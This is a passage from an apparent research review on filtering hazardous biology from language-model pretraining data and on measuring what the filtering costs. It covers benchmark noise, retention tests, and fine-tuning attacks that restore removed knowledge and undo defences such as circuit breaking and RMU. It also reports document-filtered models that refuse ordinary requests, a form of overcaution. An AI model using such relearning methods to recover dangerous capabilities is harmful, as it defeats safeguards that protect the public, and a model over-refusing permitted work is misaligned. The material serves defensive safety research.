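Standard benchmarks can sometimes rank corpora quite well. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, with up to 1 billion weights, on 25 corpora. It checked how often small models ranked two corpora in the same order as the largest models, and repeated the small-model predictions with three seeds. Small models predicted the rankings on MMLU and ARC reliably and with little compute, but rankings on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, were hard to predict at every size.

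Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used these models to find out why tests differ in this way. They define a test's signal as the range of scores across models, and its noise as how much one model's score varies between the copies saved near the end of training, with both divided by the average score. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 saved copies. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether a ranking would hold at a larger size, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither measure predicted this well alone.

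This explains why WMDP can be good at one comparison and bad at another. Filtered and unfiltered models have very different scores, so the signal is large. Two filters based on the same blocklist produce models with nearly the same scores, so the signal is small while the noise stays the same. The 25 corpora in *DataDecide* differed much more than two versions of one filter do, and its tests did not include WMDP, so we can't assume that *DataDecide*'s good results apply here.

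Heineman and colleagues also found a way to estimate noise without training extra models. They trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Tests that were noisy between checkpoints of one model were also noisy between these separately trained models. WMDP's noise could therefore be roughly estimated from the intermediate checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues released for most of their models. Checkpoints from the annealing stage would need some care, because the models were still learning science then and some of the change in their scores would reflect that learning.

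A bigger improvement came from replacing accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The next table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
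| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |

Madaan and colleagues likewise found that probabilities were less noisy than accuracy, relative to the average score, on every test where they compared the two. For filtered models, a probability measure would have to include the wrong answers as well. Madaan and colleagues also recommend cloze scoring for comparing training data. On MMLU, it reduced the standard deviation between their ten models from 0.49 points to 0.12. But cloze scoring is less useful for ranking biology filters, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had already fallen to about the level of guessing in that format.

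Averaging scores over the last few saved copies of a model helps a little. In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, this raised the share of corpus pairs that small models ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3%, across 30 tests combined. Averaging can't correct for a training run that went unusually well or badly from the start.

Repeated pretraining can distinguish a real difference between corpora from noise, but the number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap gets smaller. If WMDP scores vary between runs as much as the ARC-Challenge scores did, a developer would need about ten models per corpus for a gap of 0.81 points to equal two standard errors. For two corpora, that is 20 models, or about 310,000 chip-hours if each run used as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues' runs. Smaller models would make the repeats feasible if researchers compared the models by loss instead of exam scores.

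## Measuring what the filter costs in harmless ability

Any harm from a filter for dangerous biology should fall mainly on subjects that share vocabulary and research papers with it, such as immunology, genetics and ordinary microbiology. The filter is unlikely to make a model worse at law or history. Harm to a few related subjects barely changes overall MMLU accuracy. For example, only 166 of the 14,042 questions are about virology, so a filter that lowered a model's virology score from 50% to 25%, the level of guessing, would lower its overall score by 0.3 points.

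The three main studies therefore each include a test on a harmless subject close to the one they removed. O'Brien and colleagues use school and college biology, Chen and colleagues use MMLU's biology and chemistry questions, and Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine, use biology.

### Subjects that count as neither kept nor lost

O'Brien and colleagues sort 55 of MMLU's 57 topics into two groups. The first has 53 topics that have little to do with the filtered text. The second has high-school and college biology, which they want the model to keep. They leave out virology and medical genetics because these topics overlap heavily with the WMDP biology questions.

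The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to find unintended damage, since the filter is supposed to remove some virology. But it also means a model could lose most of its virology, which doctors and vaccine researchers need, without any effect on either retention score. For example, one of the six WMDP biology topics is viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapies and some vaccines use to carry genes into cells.

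There is good reason to expect filtering to reduce harmless ability. The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data includes a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and a report on how immune cells damage transplanted lungs. All three would be useful to a medical student and seem unlikely to help an attacker.

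Reporting virology and medical genetics as a third score would show the size of the loss without counting it as a success or a failure. Experts could also sort the 266 questions in these two topics into those a filtered model should still answer and those it should not. The score on the first group of 53 topics is not a substitute, because anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical exams make up only about 6% of its questions.

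### Is the strong filter's loss real?

The published scores on the full MMLU suggest that the strong filter slightly reduced harmless ability. The table also gives scores for PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The four-test average includes LAMBADA, in which the model predicts a passage's last word.

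| Main-stage filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | Four-test average | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 76.44% | 55.75% | 56.05% | 59.04% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 43.21% | 75.73% | 55.90% | 55.53% | 58.28% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 44.82% | 76.88% | 55.78% | 57.88% | 59.16% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43.91% | 78.35% | 55.41% | 57.37% | 59.22% |
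| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 43.16% | 77.20% | 55.67% | 56.22% | 58.68% |

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the blocklist alone lowered the average by less than a point. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA.

The strong filter's MMLU score is 1.71 points below the unfiltered model's. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain this, because MMLU has so many that the standard error of the difference is at most 0.6 points. Chance differences between training runs are a more serious possibility. Ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained on identical data had a standard deviation of 0.49 points on MMLU, so two such models would typically differ by about 0.7 points. The strong filter's loss is about two and a half times that.

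The other model whose annealing data went through only the blocklist scored 43.16%, almost the same as the strong-filter model. So two separately trained models with the same annealing filter scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model could have had a lucky run, which would exaggerate both losses, but a small real loss seems more likely than not.

The weak filter's effect on harmless ability is less clear. The unfiltered model scores 0.10 points higher than the weakly filtered model in this table, but 0.96 points higher in another table in the same paper (45.70% versus 44.74%).

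The 1.71-point loss would also look larger if researchers reported losses in the same way as benefits. The unfiltered model beats guessing by 19.92 points on MMLU, and the strong filter removed about 9% of that lead. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, it removed 46% of the lead over guessing. The filter clearly affected hazardous biology much more than general knowledge, but most people would take "no degradation" to mean a loss smaller than 9%.

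Biology questions alone probably can't account for the loss. A drop of 1.71 points is about 240 questions. MMLU's four biology topics, including virology and medical genetics, have 720 questions. If the unfiltered model answered half of these correctly and the strong-filter model only guessed, the difference would be 180 questions, so at least 60 would have to come from other topics.

Some of the drop may come from the medical topics in the group of 53, and the rest could come from science more generally. The strong filter removed many scientific papers from the annealing data and, unlike the weak filter, did not replace them with other science. This would also explain why the weak-filter model did better on MMLU. Anyone could check this explanation by comparing the released models' scores on each topic.

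### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean no drop

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A small test can fail to find a significant difference either because there is no real difference or because the test is too imprecise to detect it.

The high-school and college biology sets have only 454 questions in total, 310 from high school and 144 from college. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.1 points. If a filter truly lowered biology accuracy by four points, the measured drop would then not be statistically significant about half the time.

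An equivalence test is better suited than an ordinary significance test to showing that a filter does little harm. Before seeing any results, the developer states the largest loss of ability it would accept, called the margin. It then calculates the range of losses consistent with the results and claims equivalence only if the whole range lies within the margin. If the results are imprecise, the range is wide and the claim fails. With a significance test, imprecise results make it easier to report no significant drop.

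A developer checking for harm only needs to rule out a loss, not an improvement, so it can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. The developer adds 1.64 standard errors to the observed loss to get the largest plausible loss at the usual 95% level, then checks that this is smaller than the margin. In the next table, the standard errors for the full MMLU come from the variation between Madaan and colleagues' training runs, and the one for biology comes from the 20% assumption. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the filtered and unfiltered models get the same score.

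| Comparison with the unfiltered model | Observed loss | Standard error | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter, full MMLU, main table | 0.10 points | 0.7 | 1.2 points |
| Weak filter, full MMLU, other table | 0.96 points | 0.7 | 2.1 points |
| Strong filter, full MMLU | 1.71 points | 0.7 | 2.9 points |
| Any filter, school and college biology, equal scores | 0 points | 2.1 | 3.4 points |

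None of these would pass with a margin of one point. With a margin of 1.5 points, the weak filter would pass on the scores in one table and fail on the scores in the other. The developer has to set the margin beforehand because it could otherwise choose one that its filter happens to meet.

Even if the scores are equal, the biology set can't rule out a loss of about three points. Reducing that margin to one point would require around 5,400 questions, nearly 12 times as many as the set has. It would also require several training runs for each corpus, since extra questions don't reduce the differences between runs.

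Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. A company that sells a general assistant might accept a two-point drop in college biology scores in return for a large drop in hazardous knowledge, while a company that serves biologists might not. The margin should also be small enough that the filter's expected benefit is clearly worth the largest loss the margin allows. None of the three studies sets a margin.

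### How much usefulness a lower hazard score costs

Chen and colleagues trained models at several filter thresholds and plotted the trade-off between harmless ability and hazardous knowledge. This shows the effect of a stricter or looser filter, which comparing two models at a single setting can't. Lowering the threshold removes more documents, so hazardous knowledge should fall, and at some point harmless ability should fall too. One filter is better than another if it leaves models with less knowledge of weapons at the same level of harmless ability.

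The tests covered five kinds of harmless ability: general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose and code. Scores on multiple-choice questions are corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means no change.

For prose and code, they used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so they turned the measure around:

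score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering ÷ perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raises perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the score is 2 − 1.05 = 0.95.

The same number means different things on the two kinds of score. Perplexity falls slowly as compute rises, so a small drop in the score can represent a lot of training. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, as in the earlier worked example of compute slowdown. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 10.5 raises the loss by about 2%, and an unfiltered model could reach that loss with only about 63% of the compute. A score of 0.95 on code would then mean that more than a third of the compute was wasted for code, while the same score on MMLU means only that the model lost a twentieth of its accuracy above chance.

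Natural science suffered most from aggressive filtering, as expected for the subject closest to the target, so Chen and colleagues used it to compare their filters. At their chosen threshold, they found no significant drop on any of the five harmless tests. They don't say how large a drop could have gone undetected.

That drop could be substantial in natural science. MMLU has 757 questions on high-school and college biology and chemistry. Suppose the unfiltered model scored 35% on them, which is plausible for a model that scored 33.7% on WMDP. If one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, two standard errors would be about 3.3 points, or a third of the unfiltered model's 10-point lead over guessing. The filter could then have removed nearly as large a share of the model's harmless science knowledge as of its hazardous knowledge (33%) without producing a significant drop.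 The true loss is probably much smaller, but a fairly flat curve over several thresholds would be better evidence of this than a non-significant result at one.

Chance probably explains most of the ups and downs in the mathematics scores, since removing text about weapons should hardly affect mathematics. Mathematics may be a noisier test than the others, but changes of a similar size elsewhere on the curves could also be due to chance, whether they make the filter look better or worse.

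### How much biology survives the removal of medicine

Rathi and Radford used the same kind of curve to compare token filtering with document filtering. They trained models with 521 million weights and varied how much text each method removed. When the two methods made medical articles equally hard to predict, the models trained with token filtering consistently predicted biology papers better. This is strong evidence for token filtering because the comparison doesn't depend on one threshold.

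In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's questions about biology, which borders the filtered material, but had no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Filtering also made written answers to about 3,000 general requests very slightly worse, though they caution that this result comes from a single random seed.

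Some of the loss in biology may be intended. The filter's definition of medicine includes human physiology, immunology and medical genetics, which school and college biology courses also cover. A question about how the kidneys work could therefore count both as biology, which the model should get right, and as medicine, which it should get wrong. Experts would have to sort such questions into one subject or the other before anyone could tell how much of the loss is unintended. This would be harder for a real filter for hazardous biology, because the knowledge to keep would also be biology.

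### Learning what to refuse

A filtered model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests, and multiple-choice tests don't detect this. Developers may still want it to refuse questions about the removed subject, since a model that knows little about a subject may give confident but wrong answers.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions from HealthSearchQA and to answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They then tried the models on new examples from both collections and repeated the training with three random seeds.

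| Training data | New medical questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering with removal | Refused about twice as often as by the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Token filtering with loss masking | Refused slightly less often than by the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Refused often |

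The model trained with document filtering had evidently learned to refuse, but not which questions to refuse. This problem depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. Even then, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions much more often than the model trained on unfiltered data.

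A model that has never read about medicine is better at recognising medical questions, Rathi and Radford suggest, because it only has to tell words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. They found support for this when they tested how well each model's internal signals distinguished different kinds of text. Filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but small models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. A developer might therefore be unable to teach such a model to refuse questions about one removed subject while answering questions about another.

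The experiment also doesn't test the hardest harmless questions. Its ordinary requests came from the Alpaca set with medical questions removed, so most were probably far from medicine. A developer filtering for dangerous virology would need to know whether the model refuses to explain how a flu vaccine works. If unfamiliar words trigger its refusals, the model might well refuse, because such a question can share many terms with a dangerous one. For the same reason, it might answer a dangerous question phrased in everyday language.

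### Different versions for different users

Some people have good reasons to need what a filter removes. For companies that keep their weights private, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Instead of training the second model from scratch, the company could continue training the filtered model on the removed text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the company but still expensive for an attacker. Unlike an attacker, the company already has the removed text.

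O'Brien and colleagues propose doing this with one model. The company would keep the removed knowledge in a database that the model could use only when working for trusted users. This needs no second round of training, and the company could withdraw a user's access at any time. But the model would have to work with material it had never been trained on, and its answers would depend on what the database contained.

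Both proposals are attractive if most users never need the removed knowledge. A loss in virology would then matter much less in the public version, provided that specialists could recover the knowledge. Checking whether they could would also require a retention test, because a retrained model might regain its WMDP score and still be worse at virology research than a model whose training included the same papers throughout.

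Separate versions also have drawbacks that no test measures. The company has to decide whom to trust with the full version, and a student or a doctor at a small hospital may find it harder to qualify than a researcher at a well-known university. Developers of open-weight models can't use this approach in the same way, because anyone who obtained the full version could pass it on. They could release only the filtered weights and offer the full version through their own servers.

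The strongest objection to filtering is that it may have to remove much of ordinary science before a capable model becomes useless to an attacker. If so, most biologists and chemists would need the unfiltered version, and the company would have to either vet much of the scientific community or accept that its public model was a poor scientific assistant. The benefits lost in medicine and basic research could outweigh the reduction in risk.

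The published retention scores can't show whether filtering makes a model less useful for harmless research. They come from fairly weak models, and the questions closest to the removed subjects are mostly at school and college level. A model could keep its score on those questions and still be much less helpful to someone designing a vaccine trial or working out why an experiment failed. To measure that loss, researchers would have to give stronger filtered and unfiltered models the same research tasks and have specialists compare the results.

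## Testing whether further training restores the knowledge

A released model's low hazardous-knowledge score doesn't show how the model would score after further training. To measure fine-tuning resistance, researchers continue training the filtered model on text about the removed subject, test it at intervals, and plot its scores against the amount of training. They then compare this curve with the unfiltered model's scores.

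Even a perfect filter offers only limited resistance to further training, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still learn it as it would anything new. How fast it learns depends on its size, its general knowledge and the text used for further training, and a narrow filter changes none of these much. A developer can hope to make relearning slow and costly, but not to prevent it.

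### Two ways to read the curve

Researchers can fix a training budget and ask how much of the lost ground the model has recovered by then:

(score after training − score before training) ÷ (unfiltered score − score before training)

If the unfiltered model scores 43%, a filtered model that rises from 35% to 39% has recovered half of the gap. Researchers can instead measure how much training the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered one.

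The two readings can rank defences in opposite orders. In this invented example, the unfiltered model scores 43%, and two protected models start from different scores. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on one batch of text.)

| Further training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 35% |
| 100 steps | 38% | 35% |
| 1,000 steps | 41% | 38% |
| 10,000 steps | 42% | 43% |

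After 1,000 steps, model A has recovered 14 of its 16 missing points (88%) and model B has recovered 3 of 8 (38%), so B looks more resistant at that point. But B matches the unfiltered model by 10,000 steps and A doesn't, so A looks more resistant if the goal is a full match. An attacker would probably prefer A because it regains most of its knowledge in 100 steps. A developer who tested the models only before release would also prefer A, because it starts with the lower score.

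Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting how much training it takes to close a quarter, half and nine-tenths of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Matching the unfiltered model is an arbitrary goal, since that model may know much more or much less than an attacker needs.

The result also depends on which model the retrained one is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model the same further training and plotted its scores alongside the others, which shows whether the filtered model is still at a disadvantage after both have trained on the same new text. Rathi and Radford instead compared each retrained model with the unfiltered model as it was at the end of pretraining. That target is easier to reach, because the retrained model can make up for missing knowledge with facts the unfiltered model never learned.

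### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues retrained the unfiltered model, the two main filtered models, and unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. The retraining text was the biology part of the forget corpus, which contains 24,453 documents. They trained each model on all the documents twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps.

Circuit breaking adds a small set of extra weights at several depths in a finished model. It trains them to leave the model's internal signals unchanged on harmless text and, on hazardous text, to turn those signals in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use them. O'Brien and colleagues chose this method because an earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to tampering.

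They also tried a variant with latent adversarial training, in which an automatic search looks for changes to the model's internal activations that would bring out the hazardous knowledge, and the model learns to withstand them. The aim is to suppress knowledge that ordinary tests would miss.

Before retraining, the circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions. Retraining reversed that order, and the filtered models resisted retraining best both on those questions and with cloze scoring. They regained some of the missing knowledge but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end.

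O'Brien and colleagues show these results only as graphs and don't state in the text how far the scores rose. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to compare filters. A model that recovered a tenth of the gap and one that recovered half would both still score below the unfiltered model, but they would offer very different protection. A short table of scores at a few points in the training would show how much of the gap the model recovered.

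The abstract describes filtering as over an order of magnitude more resistant than earlier defences. This compares a run of 10,000 steps with defences that, according to the paper, attackers could consistently undo within several hundred steps. The filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered model when the run ended, so catching up by this method would take more than 300 million tokens of training. This run leaves open whether it would take twice as much or a hundred times as much.

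Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model might have made it slightly harder to retrain, but O'Brien and colleagues don't claim a clear improvement. One would expect only a small gain if filtering had already removed most of the knowledge, because circuit breaking mainly blocks access to knowledge that remains in the model.

### Retraining on unrelated text

The two defences differed most clearly when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

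Like the unlearned models in the 2024 studies, the models protected by circuit breaking must have kept the answers in their weights. The filtered models had little or nothing for the unrelated training to uncover. A score that stays low after such training is better evidence that the knowledge is missing than a low score alone, because a model whose knowledge is only suppressed can score just as low.

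A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents could also disable circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing. Losing the protection this way seems much less likely with a filtered model, unless the documents cover the removed subject.

Filtering protects against some kinds of unwanted behaviour better than others. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two 1.7-billion-weight models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data of one of them. After about 1,200 steps of training on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was on average only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did better in this test. The models were small, but the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities such as a readiness to comply.

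### Is 300 million tokens a lot?

O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to restore biological knowledge by fine-tuning models with at least a billion weights. Four ran for 20 steps or fewer, and the other six ran for between 398 and 3,000 steps. The new test was more than three times as long as the longest of these studies.

Comparing tests by steps can be misleading, because some studies use many more examples per step than others. Counting repeats, the new test used 160,000 examples, about two and a half times as many as the largest earlier tests, which used at most 64,000. A long test also doesn't mean that an attacker needs that much training. Łucki and colleagues ran the 3,000-step test, but they could restore most of an unlearned model's score with as few as ten examples.

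The attack was tiny compared with pretraining. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours for pretraining on a slightly different type of chip. Training for ten times as long would still have taken only about 2% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

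The attack's training text was also small compared with the text the filter had removed. The strong filter took out roughly 42 billion tokens of main-stage text. If about 11% of that concerned the target, as Llama's labels suggest, the model missed some 4.6 billion relevant tokens in the main stage alone. The attack supplied about 7% of that amount, and half of what it supplied was repetition. The comparison is rough, since a model probably learns more per token from a research paper than from a typical web page. But it gives a simple reason why the knowledge didn't fully return, and it suggests more text might restore more of it.

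O'Brien and colleagues say that the budget is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the additional steps require few extra resources. The number of steps alone is therefore a weak measure of protection.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

Restoring a model's knowledge by fine-tuning shows that at least one attack works, but failing to restore it doesn't rule out that another attack would. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that other attacks would probably recover more knowledge.

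Their averaging adds to the problem. They retrained each model four times, twice adjusting all its weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones, and plotted the average of the four runs. An attacker would keep only the best model. If one kind of training restored much more knowledge than the other, the average would hide the difference, though the shaded range around each curve would be wide. The highest score from any run is more informative for a worst-case estimate, provided that researchers retest that model on new questions to remove the effect of luck.

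In another respect, the test favored the attacker, because the retraining text included the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP biology questions. A real attacker probably wouldn't have text so closely matched to what they wanted to know. The filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one despite this advantage, which makes the result more impressive.

The same overlap would make a full recovery hard to interpret. If a filtered model regained its WMDP score after training on those papers, it might still lack much of the unfiltered model's knowledge of hazardous topics that the papers don't cover. Researchers could check this by leaving one of the benchmark's six topics out of the retraining papers and then testing the model on that topic.

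### Whether good data are the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker may find it harder to get suitable text than to pay for the computation. They note that WMDP and its collections of text cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think good retraining data could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these papers, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for it.

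The argument is plausible, but $200,000 is a poor guide to the price of retraining text. That sum also covers writing the questions, which someone retraining a model doesn't need. A collection also doesn't have to be as carefully selected as WMDP's to be useful. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it.

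Researchers could safely test how the size and quality of the training data affect recovery by using a stand-in subject such as medicine. They could retrain a filtered model on different collections, from a few expert reviews to a large unsorted sample, and measure how much knowledge each restores. If a rough collection worked nearly as well as a careful one, the difficulty of gathering good data would do little to prevent recovery. The result would probably depend on the subject, because some subjects have a large public literature and others have hardly any.

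Further training may restore filtered knowledge more easily in models of biological sequences, such as the genome model Evo 2. Sequence data is sorted by organism, which makes it easy to filter but also makes the removed sequences easier to find again than expert text scattered over the web. Results from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much further training it would take to undo a filter on a genome model.

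### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining their filtered models needed to match the unfiltered one. They trained each filtered model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did at the end of pretraining. They tried several training settings for each model and kept the fastest, which approximates a determined attacker better than an average over different attacks would.

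For comparison, they applied RMU to unfiltered models. This unlearning method scrambles a model's internal signals for unwanted text while trying to keep its signals for other text the same. They used PubMed papers as the unwanted text and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, as the other text.

| Protection, models with 1.8 billion weights | Retraining tokens needed, relative to RMU |
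|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 |

Token removal resisted further training much better than the other methods, probably because the model had to learn medical vocabulary as well as medical facts. Document filtering was only modestly better than unlearning.

RMU nevertheless looked like the strongest protection before retraining. The unlearned model's loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. A model that treated all the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of about 11.5, so RMU had left the model almost unable to predict even the ordinary words in medical text. The loss then dropped steeply within a couple of retraining steps, far too soon for the model to have relearned medicine, whereas the models trained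 on filtered data improved gradually.

The advantage of 1.5 for document filtering seems hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for filtering over circuit breaking. The studies used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, but two other differences probably matter more.

The published ratio depends partly on Rathi and Radford's choice to count all the training up to a full match. The unlearned model's loss fell so quickly at first that most of its training tokens were presumably spent closing the last part of the gap. An attacker who would accept a model slightly worse than the original might therefore need far fewer tokens to undo RMU than to undo document filtering. The ratio does not reflect that difference.

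The filters also differed in how much they removed. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed far more than its target to avoid missing anything. Rathi and Radford set their document classifier to balance misses against false positives, so more of the target probably stayed in the corpus. A model that still knows a fair amount of medicine has less to relearn. Document filtering can therefore be a weak or a strong defence, depending on the threshold.

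In the largest models, the compute slowdown from token removal was more than 200 times that from document filtering, yet the model trained with token removal needed only about nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered model to recover the knowledge. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much training to undo the filter. Developers would have to measure relearning directly to know how much further training a filter can withstand.

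These results all measure loss on medical text rather than answers to medical questions. Some of what the models relearned was probably the style of research papers, so a retrained model could predict PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered one and still give worse medical advice. It could also do well on exam questions before its loss fully recovered. Testing the retrained models on the medical exams would have shown which happened.

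### Whether larger models relearn faster

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the knowledge through retraining. This share fell with model size for every kind of protection, but it fell faster for RMU, an unlearning method, than for filtering, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with size.

Restoring the knowledge in a larger model can take a smaller share of pretraining but more compute and text. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, which takes about 100 times the compute. If the share needed for recovery fell from 1% to 0.3%, the attacker would still need 30 times as much compute and three times as many tokens. Whether that protects the model depends on what the attacker lacks. An attacker could easily find three times as much medical text, but three times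 as much expert text on a rare technique might not exist.

Filtering lowers knowledge more in larger models, but these models also need proportionally less further training to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts, which partly offsets the larger drop. Both effects probably occur because larger models learn more from the same text.

A leading open-weight model would be far larger than the models tested, and neither study can show how much text it would need to regain the removed knowledge. Such a model may also have learned much more of the surrounding science, which should help it learn from new papers on the removed subject. Developers who rely on a filter would have to repeat the retraining test for each generation of models.

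### Alternatives to removing the text

Some researchers try to match a filtered model's resistance to further training without relying on a filter to find all the unwanted text. One method, gradient masking, is used during pretraining and is a form of what Rathi and Radford call gradient routing. For each batch of text, the training procedure calculates how far to adjust each weight, and this set of adjustments is called the gradient. With masking, training on text about the unwanted subject adjusts only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

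Shilov and colleagues explored this approach in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Its main advantage is that it might tolerate labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, the model may also use them for unlabelled documents on the same subject, so that what it learns from those documents ends up in the part the developer will delete. With filtering, the whole model learns from any document the filter misses. The drawbacks are that the developer has to change the training procedure and that some of the unwanted knowledge may end up outside the reserved weights.

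To use distillation, a developer applies unlearning to a finished model, then trains a new model to imitate its output. Knowledge that the unlearned model still holds but no longer shows should mostly not transfer, because the new model copies the old one's output, not its weights. According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a model made this way can match one trained only on harmless data.

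Lee and colleagues' method is a promising answer to the main weakness of unlearning, but it requires training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues' models had at most 500 million weights and that their fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 500 steps, so the method has had a much shorter test than O'Brien and colleagues' filters. A fair comparison would give a filtered, a gradient-masked and a distilled model the same pretraining data and the same attacks, and continue until each matched the unfiltered model.

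### Testing for a dangerous result instead

A developer about to release a model may care more about how capable retraining could make it than about how long retraining takes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models.

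The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, instead of only training it on more text. In biology, the model could browse the web while it worked on tasks related to creating threats. In cybersecurity, it was trained on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. These tasks are closer to practical misuse than a multiple-choice exam.

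The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

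OpenAI has more expertise and better training tools than most attackers, so its failure to reach the level is more informative than a failure by a small outside team. But it was judging its own product, and outsiders can't easily assess how hard it tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Wallace and colleagues describe extensive fine-tuning without reporting the number of examples or steps.

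The study also can't show how well any filtering of the model's training data worked. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other finished models, which differ from it in many ways, rather than with a copy trained on unfiltered data. A low result could reflect missing knowledge, limited general ability or an attack that was too weak. Because the biology model could browse, a high result could have come from facts it looked up rather than relearned.

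Retraining a matched pair of models shows how much a filter adds, which helps a developer choose between corpora. A worst-case test helps the developer decide whether to release a particular model, but its result can go out of date. In August 2025, a model weaker than o3 added little to what attackers could already get. A more capable open-weight model would need a new comparison, even if its developer had used the same filter.

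## Knowledge the model is given or works out for itself

A filtered model may answer a hazardous question correctly even if no document in its training data stated the answer. A user or a search tool can put the answer in the prompt, or the model may work it out from related text that passed the filter. WMDP gives the model only a question and its answer options, so it can't test the first case and only partly tests the second.

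### Giving the model the passage

O'Brien and colleagues built a separate test of how well a filtered model answers questions when given a relevant passage. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology part of the forget corpus and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The closed-book version gives the model only the question and its four options. The open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

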